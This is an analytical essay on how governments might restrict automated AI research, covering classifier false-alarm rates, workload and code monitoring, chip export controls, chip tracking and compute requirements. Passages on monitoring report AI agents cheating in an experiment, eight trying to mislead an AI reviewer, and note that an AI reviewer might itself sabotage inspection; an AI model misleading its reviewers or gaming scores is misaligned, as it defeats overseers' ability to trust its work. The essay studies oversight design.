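A filter on prompts and outputs could also produce mostly false alarms if restricted research is rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 is restricted research, and a classifier catches 99% of it while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are restricted, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so only about 9% of its 1,098 flags are correct. At these rates, a service with 100 million sessions a day would have about a million false alarms daily.

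A lower false-alarm rate would make a much larger share of the flags correct. If Anthropic's original filter affected only 0.03% of all traffic, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.03% of ordinary requests. At that rate, about 77% of the flags in the example would be correct. But a filter can achieve so low a rate by looking only for the most obvious cases, and it may then miss far more than 1% of the research.

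Checking each flag again also helps. If a second classifier with the same error rates examined the 1,098 flagged sessions and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep 98 of the real cases and about 10 false alarms, so about 91% of the remaining flags would be right. But the two classifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes, because both could mistake the weather engineer's kernel for AI development.

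How accurate a filter needs to be depends on what happens after it flags someone. Sending a user to a slightly weaker model is a minor nuisance, so a company may tolerate many errors. But Scher's draft agreement would make some research illegal, perhaps punishable by prison, and a flag that is right 9% of the time would be weak grounds for searching someone's office.

These calculations also assume that nobody is trying to evade the filter. Scher warns that users, or the AI systems themselves, might disguise their work. A careful researcher could split a project into small, ordinary programming questions. Scher expects companies to find it easy to add AI research to the uses their classifiers detect, but much harder to prove to outsiders that they check everything. The filter also doesn't cover models running on unmonitored chips.

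### Workloads, code and research plans

Regulators could look at evidence besides prompts. Scher's 28 mechanisms include whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors for finding secret projects, as well as audits and record-keeping for known organisations. Five of the 28, such as training researchers in the rules, don't verify anything by themselves, and Scher describes some of the others as not ready for use. More fundamentally, the catalogue doesn't settle which research an agreement should prohibit, so it can't show that inspectors could recognise prohibited research.

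Workload monitoring examines how chips behave instead of what people write. Automated systems could measure a chip's power use and memory traffic, record which organisation is using it, and estimate what kind of job it is running. Cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. This monitoring might distinguish training from inference, which would be enough to enforce a ban on all new training, though such a ban would also stop students from training models. Scher concedes that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way. A half-hour training run to make a small model more honest might look just like one to make it better at coding, because the chip does the same arithmetic in both.

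Automated code review could reveal more about the purpose of the work. An AI reviewer could read all of a company's code and experiment records and tell inspectors only whether it had found restricted research. This would reduce the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspectors learn too much. Scher sees two main difficulties. Inspectors would need proof that the review took place every time, and they would have to trust the AI reviewer, even though someone might trick it or it might itself sabotage the inspection.

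Chen and colleagues' experiment included a small working version of this. Before each run, one AI reviewer checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's written description of its method. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, and the scoring system did not score code without it.

A later check of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent had only resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of those eight reached the top three in its group. That is encouraging, but the check may have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. Their reviewers also had fairly concrete rules to apply, whereas deciding whether a new training method would advance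 frontier AI takes much more judgement.

Pre-registration requires researchers to submit their plans for approval before they start. In the experiment, each agent wrote its description before seeing any results and could not change it afterwards. Scher thinks pre-registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, and would leave cheats with fewer excuses because they would have had to evade the system deliberately. But pre-registration depends on predicting where research will lead, which is often impossible. The safety researcher, for example, might register a project on deception and discover a method that improves every kind of training.

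### Tiers by scale and by developer

Regulators could set tiers for AI research like those in the chemical weapons treaty, but based on the amount of computing used instead of tonnage. They might exempt small experiments, require reports on medium-sized ones and review the plans for the largest. The student wouldn't have to file a report, and neither would the weather engineer, who isn't training a model.

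Automated research would cause problems for the lowest tier, because agents can run so many small experiments. Each run in Chen and colleagues' study used one chip for about half an hour, which any workable threshold would exempt, but the 1,601 runs together used about 800 chip-hours. A threshold would therefore have to apply to a project's or an organisation's total over a month or a year, much as the chemical thresholds apply to a plant's yearly output. Someone could then divide a project among several organisations to stay below it. Scher also points out that clusters large enough for many useful experiments are small enough to be "effectively undetectable", although researchers often need larger experiments to test whether an idea still works at scale.

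Developers could also set tiers by user. Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again share the same weights, and Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards for life scientists it has vetted. A similar licence could give safety researchers fuller access to a model than the public gets. But if the developer issued the licences, it would decide which of its possible competitors could use its best tools, so an independent body would be a better choice.

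Tiers by developer would put the heaviest duties on the firms whose research matters most. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, suggest a threshold that could identify these firms. A company crosses it when giving up AI agents would harm its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. They recommend that by then the company should understand how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect its own agents using large amounts of compute without permission. Limits on the compute available to each experiment could help with this. Clymer and colleagues meant the threshold as a guide to preparation rather than a legal trigger. It would be hard to enforce because no company would lay off half its researchers to test whether it had crossed the threshold. A regulator could more easily use a list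 of named firms.

The best argument for separating by place is that a few firms do the most consequential work. They have the strongest models, and their researchers often start using a new one before the public can. They also have unpublished training methods and large numbers of chips. A rule for these firms wouldn't affect the student or the weather engineer, and nobody would need to read their prompts. Inspectors could also work on site at the firms, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

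Restricting the search to these firms also makes the classifier much more useful. Suppose one session in five in a frontier developer's research division is restricted. With the same error rates as before, of every 1,000 sessions the classifier would flag 198 restricted ones and 8 ordinary ones, so 96% of its flags would be right. Inspectors would still have to separate restricted tasks from ordinary ones inside the firm, where product, safety and frontier research share code and staff. But they could see each project's budget, instructions and benchmarks, which aren't available to an outside filter.

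Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic's filter restricts outsiders while the company uses its best model for its own frontier research. He argued that the frontier therefore still advances and the imbalance of power grows. Anthropic could answer that it only meant to avoid helping less careful developers. Howard's objection is stronger if the aim is to slow automated research in general, because the filter exempts Anthropic, one of the few places where a restriction would matter most.

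Firms could get around a rule based on where research is done by moving the work to a contractor, a university or another country. Regulators could extend the rule to anyone who uses a listed firm's chips or unreleased models, but this wouldn't cover a secret project with its own chips and models. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for any ban. At present, such a project would also need people with rare skills. Scher roughly estimates that only tens of thousands of researchers worldwide are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for governments to track many of them. If AI systems come to do the research without human experts, anyone with enough chips and a copy of a capable model could do it, and a list of firms and researchers would be much less useful.

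## AI chips as a substitute chokepoint: who makes and holds them

Automated AI research lacks a chokepoint of its own, but even a secret project would need AI chips, and only a few companies can make good ones. A government might therefore control the chips as a substitute, though they aren't the hazard that worries people about the research.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone can easily copy published data and algorithms, and a government can't measure talent well or restrict it without restricting people's freedom. Compute comes from physical machines, which gives it four properties that help a controller. It is detectable in large amounts, because training a big model takes thousands of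 chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated in a few firms. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but they rate a trained model, which is just a file, high only on supply chain concentration.

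### Finding, refusing and measuring compute

Large clusters of AI chips are easier for outsiders to detect than small ones because they use more power. A server with eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, draws 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from an electricity company, but 750 need just under one megawatt and 16 need about 20 kilowatts. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding it wouldn't show which models it runs.

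Governments can also require owners to report their chips. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Excludability has been weaker in practice, because a company can rent chips it isn't allowed to buy. Chinese developers have trained models in data centres in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. The owners could have turned them away, but no American rule clearly required it until November 2026. Only the holder of a chip can refuse to let others use it, so a government benefits from excludability only if it can tell the holder what to do.

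Compute is still easy to quantify. American rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. TPP measures only peak speed, as the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s did, so it overstates the practical performance of chips with slow memory.

### From lithography machines to data centres

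Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, puts ASML's output at about 70 of these machines a year. Inside each one, a laser strikes droplets of tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Only the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct it. Developing the machine cost tens of billions of dollars.

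Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Only ASML and Nikon make the best of these, called immersion machines, which can produce chips down to the generation known as 7 nanometres. Some analysts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV if they accepted a large loss of efficiency.

A factory then makes the processor, and a packaging firm joins it to high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data quickly). The designer sells the finished product to data centres.

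| Step | Main firms | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung | About 90% and 10% of contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the world's supply |
| Design of graphics chips for data centres | Nvidia | Over 90% (2021–2023) |
| Data centres | A few large cloud companies and many smaller ones | About 140 sites of more than 100 megawatts (2023) |

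The shares for fabrication and design are several years old, and the design figure leaves out other kinds of AI chips, such as Google's. Nvidia's share also overstates how much its refusal to sell would hurt buyers. A customer whom Nvidia turned away could try AMD or, in China, Huawei, but no company other than ASML sells EUV machines. TSMC makes AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so a control on fabrication would be harder to avoid than a control on one designer.

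Regulators need the cooperation of a few firms to enforce a rule on new AI chips, but the chips are no longer concentrated once they are sold, so a rule on existing chips would have to cover every data centre that holds them.

### What ASML gave the Netherlands

EUV machines have been under export control since 2019. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to also restrict sales of DUV immersion machines to China. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments about whether owning a strong chokepoint gave the Dutch any influence over American decisions.

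In October 2022 the US government restricted its own chip equipment makers, which officials described as a way to show the Dutch that American firms would share the cost. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, but the Dutch rules followed only in June, and later licences let the Dutch equipment maker ASML keep shipping into January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales of DUV immersion lithography machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023.

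Dylan concludes that the Dutch had little leverage. The two sides had agreed the schedule in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after American officials learned of them. In October 2023 the United States extended its own law to less advanced ASML machines, and the Dutch adopted a matching rule the next year. No former American official mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for not acting sooner. The officials had held back mainly to protect the alliance, and many thought they should have moved faster.

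Dylan's conditions for leverage over a stronger country are that it can't easily replace the item, that it would lose more than the holder from a cut-off, and that the holder can withstand escalation. ASML depends too heavily on the United States for a threat to cut off supply to be credible. It builds EUV machines under an American licence, and their light source comes from a subsidiary in San Diego.

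The interviews are recollections, and American officials have some reason to play down what they conceded. They also concern Dutch influence over Washington, not whether the allies together can deny something to China. The case is fairly encouraging on the second point, because the United States could get the holder of the chokepoint to comply. But the bargaining gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up on the next best machines.

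China comes closer than the Netherlands to meeting Dylan's conditions. It can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for goods from chips to military equipment. In late November 2026, days after a new American chip rule, China extended a pause on those restrictions. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* quotes a Chinese official researcher saying that Beijing still has "many options".

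### The American export rules

The present controls began in October 2022 with a rule covering advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) describes that rule and extends the controls on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later it tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make on their customers.

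The newest rule, released on 16 November 2026, covers rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will let companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, use more than 12 million TPP (roughly 750 H100s). Data centres that already rent out more than this to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that reports its shipments each month. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts to users.

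The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had supported a bill to give it the power to control remote access.

While adding these rules, the government loosened another. In January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications to sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Under the conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States.

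Few H200s reached Chinese data centres, mostly because Beijing didn't want them there. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that about 600,000 of them, 800 times the number in the new rental threshold, were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

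Beijing is protecting its own chipmakers. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) judged in August that Chinese-made chips already dominated the domestic market. Chinese import limits now bring these companies customers, as Baums argued the American controls had. But a large share of a protected market doesn't prove that the chips are good or plentiful. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites reports that the controls left Chinese factories with too little equipment and low yields of usable chips. China may accept worse chips for some years to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off again.

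Estimates of smuggling are necessarily rough. Hindustan Times reports an Institute for Progress forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. These figures are projections, not counts of seized or missing chips, and stricter enforcement of the November rule would change them.

### Whether the controls have widened and leaked

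Lind and Mastanduno predicted from the history of CoCom that the chip controls would widen, leak and strain alliances. Officials called the original policy a "high fence" around a "small yard", but the controls have since widened from chips and equipment to memory, then to rented computing and five more countries. The H200 decision shows that a government can also narrow its controls when it wants a better relationship with the rival or listens to its exporters. In November the United States also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The rule had sorted countries into tiers and controlled exports of some model weights.

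The controls have leaked too, though less through smuggling than CoCom's history might suggest. The Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but did not issue a replacement until November 2026. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies. In the Institute for Progress forecast, renting would supply more than four times as much compute as smuggling. CoCom's members worried about one another's cheating, but the largest gap in the chip controls was in the US government's own rules. Its agencies disagreed so strongly that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the replacement rule that Commerce issued.

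Export controls may cost the seller less than their critics expect. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive replied that the rule would not affect total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Refusing a sale costs little while demand exceeds supply, but that could change quickly if supply caught up.

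All these rules are meant to hold back China and a few other countries. They don't limit how many chips Anthropic or OpenAI can use for automated research in the United States. A control on the research itself would need to cover chips everywhere, including in the country where they are designed.

### Locating and counting chips

New chips would be easier to track than those already sold. A registry could list each chip when it leaves the factory, and owners could report every sale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips there against the registry, much as nuclear inspectors check a plant's fuel against its records. To find the chips already sold, governments would have to combine sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers' reports, and they could never be sure they had found them all.

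Some of this has begun for commercial reasons. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong alone. The tool helps an honest company pass a Commerce Department audit, but it can't find chips whose owner doesn't run it.

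*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are in the first group because they already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Coarse power monitoring is also in that group, although it can't by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Identity checks on customers are near-term because someone refused by one cloud company can split the work among several others.

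On-chip metering, in which the chip counts its own operations, still requires research and development. In one design, each chip contains 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors, and each block stops working when its licence runs out. Together the blocks would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but nobody has published a working prototype. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

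Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If work began in January 2027, the meters would come into wide use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that the concentration of chipmaking that would let governments require them may not last much longer than the development and rollout take. Ansari argues that a chip only has to reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, rather than prevent it, which is at least a modest standard.

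### Declared and monitored clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could start with existing chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones from the factory and puts every large cluster in a declared, monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

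The agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit of 16 chips fits these thresholds fairly well. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40% of that speed would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a permitted private cluster could therefore carry out a run that requires approval without getting it, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

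The limit is less than a fortieth of the amount that the November rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence, and it would apply to universities and ordinary businesses everywhere. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. People could still run existing models on monitored chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They also propose separate limits on research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving models without larger training runs.

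### Chips and fissile material

Proposals of this kind borrow from nuclear safeguards, but chips differ from plutonium and highly enriched uranium in ways that matter to an inspector.

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian value | Modest outside nuclear power and research | Very high and rising |
| Number in use | Kilograms matter, at relatively few sites | Millions, in data centres around the world |
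| Lifetime | Thousands of years or more | Several years before owners usually replace them |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb | No |
| Does possession reveal purpose? | Often, at weapon grade | Hardly ever |

The short lifetime of chips is the one clear advantage for a controller. Plutonium hidden in 1980 can still be used in a bomb, while hidden chips break down and fall behind newer ones. If governments controlled new production for five or six years, they would have much less to fear from chips they had failed to find. However, an old chip can still do whatever it could do before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Chinese companies wanted H200s even though these were two generations behind Nvidia's best.

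Chips can be reused, which makes them harder to control. Every new bomb takes more fissile material, but a secret cluster can train one model after another. Trained models are also easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, so a single undetected training run could supply many users who never had a large cluster of their own.

In these respects a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, so inspectors would have to keep checking what it is doing, as they do at enrichment plants. They would also lack one of their best nuclear tools, wiping surfaces to collect traces of material, because a chip leaves no particles behind when someone moves it.

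There is also no lasting equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity for AI chips, because the number of chips that should worry an inspector falls as AI researchers' methods improve.

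## How much computing AI research needs

A limit on AI chips can hold back automated research only if the research needs more chips than someone can hide. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s, but no known method could reliably find every private cluster of that size. A government that tracks every large data centre would probably catch research that needs 16,000 chips, but it would miss some of the research if 16 are enough to advance frontier AI.

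"Compute" can mean the total operations a project uses or the speed of the hardware it has at one time. A small cluster can make up for low speed by running longer. Eight H100s working at 40% of their top speed would take less than four days to do 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and about a year to do 10<sup>23</sup>.

### What past innovations cost

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing researchers had used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining. Barnett chose these improvements because developers had used them in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or earlier versions of these two open-weight models, not because other researchers cited them often. For each improvement, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted the speed of the researchers' hardware.

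One of the 36 is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current chatbots. Its inventors used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Barnett found that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on total operations at around 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the amount used to train OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Barnett concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries, which already have enough chips.

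The figure for eight H100s is less certain than the one for total operations, because 13 of the 36 entries give no hardware speed. These include 10 of the 12 innovations that took more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and their developers probably used large clusters. The innovation that took the most computation would have needed nearly four years on eight H100s. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, since most of them do the same mathematics more efficiently, but some of these needed many chips at once. Researchers used hardware equal to about 480 H100s to test one of them, a method of splitting a training run across chips.

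Barnett also counts only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests on larger models. But researchers with plenty of compute had little reason to use it sparingly, and might have managed with less. The catalogue doesn't cover the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or any improvements to training after pretraining.

Innovations are also taking more computing to develop. Total computation grew about 2.5-fold a year among the innovations that needed a significant amount of it, and hardware speed grew about 2.1-fold a year across the catalogue. If both trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A cap that was still 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025 could then slow research.

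### Gains that depend on scale

A small experiment may also fail to show how valuable an idea is. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this scale.

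Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the previous standard design, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolate that it had reached about 350-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data, added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct.

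The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the 350-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. If it is roughly right, a compute limit would stop people from using the best ideas in large models and also make those ideas harder to recognise, because an idea that looks modest or even harmful in a small test may help a lot in a large model. Scher also cites Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on the opposite problem, that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly.

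OpenAI's spending on compute suggests that experiments matter a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A company with fewer chips might run its experiments with less compute, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have used so much if it thought small tests were enough.

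These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett's catalogue includes both changes that Gundlach and colleagues found so important, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Discovering the Transformer took little compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute, so its inventors didn't need a giant model to see the benefit. The research behind Chinchilla scaling took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much as the Transformer, but 16 H100s could still do that in about six months. A patient group with a permitted private cluster could therefore have made either discovery, provided it didn't waste much compute on failed ideas first.

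Turning such discoveries into a frontier model takes much more computing. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) presents DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better methods can make up for worse hardware. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train it, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but even if it is correct, 16 chips would need about 20 years to provide that many hours.

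### Whether labour can replace compute

Automation would greatly increase the labour available for research without adding any chips for experiments. More labour might still help, since researchers with more time can design experiments better and choose them more carefully, but they would need chips to run those experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the trade-off with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function:

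*F* = (*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1−*γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>)<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

*F* is the effective research effort, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is the research labour, whether people or AI systems do it. The weight *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If *σ* is above 1, extra labour can largely make up for scarce compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits what any amount of labour can achieve. At exactly 1, the formula becomes *F* = *K*<sup>*γ*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>.

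Suppose compute and labour have equal weight and both start at 1. AI then multiplies research labour by 100, while compute stays the same. Later, a regulator halves the compute available for experiments.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort after the regulator halves compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 | 29% |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 5% |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the original research effort, and a regulator could cancel that gain by halving the compute. If the elasticity is 2, the same cut in compute would hardly slow the research.

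Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest they can easily replace researchers with compute. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58.

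The second approach counts experiments close to the size of a frontier model instead of raw compute. If a company's research compute grows tenfold but training a frontier model also takes ten times as much compute, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

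The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which especially weakens the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

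How much compute research needs affects both the risk of runaway acceleration and how well a control on chips would work. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, a runaway is possible only if each improvement in algorithms makes further improvements sufficiently easier to find. In that case even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually have set one off, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, a runaway is at least possible. A control on chips would therefore slow research considerably if compute is the bottleneck, but a runaway is less likely in that case. It is more likely if labour can replace compute, and then a control on experimental compute would do little to stop it.

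This contrast is weaker if the control covers all AI chips, because automated researchers also run on them. Halving both the chips for experiments and the number of automated researchers would halve research effort at any elasticity, as long as people did little of the work. To do this, the regulator would have to find the chips that run the automated researchers as well as those that run the experiments.

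A compute bottleneck wouldn't make automated research harmless, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and companies that depend on compute could still progress quickly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself, without more people or chips, if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. They stress that both numbers are very uncertain and that the second has been rising.

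### How quickly a threshold loses its force

Better algorithms also weaken any rule based on a fixed amount of compute, because they let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Faster machines made the old supercomputer limits obsolete, but a training threshold can become obsolete even without better chips. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 / log *r* years.

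Estimates of *r* differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023, finds that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall per year, usually rounded to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates close to this, including Amodei's guess of about 4.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a rate of 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then measured how much capability rises with compute when the training method stays the same. They credited the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms. But they had suitable data for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The most recent family alone implies a rate of about 20, and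 an older one implies 4.

The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from training after pretraining. The estimate comes from a line fitted through the models that had used the least compute for their level of capability. It may be too high, because developers tune newer models more closely to the benchmarks, which makes them look more efficient than they are.

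| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Range | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.8 to 6.3 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 16 to 60 | 1.1 years |

Suppose a model that can automate AI research takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, a hundred times the limit in the draft agreement. After the times in the table, a developer could train an equally capable model without exceeding the limit. After twice those times, training it would take only 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under three weeks. Reaching that point would take more than eight years at the lowest rate and a little over two at the highest.

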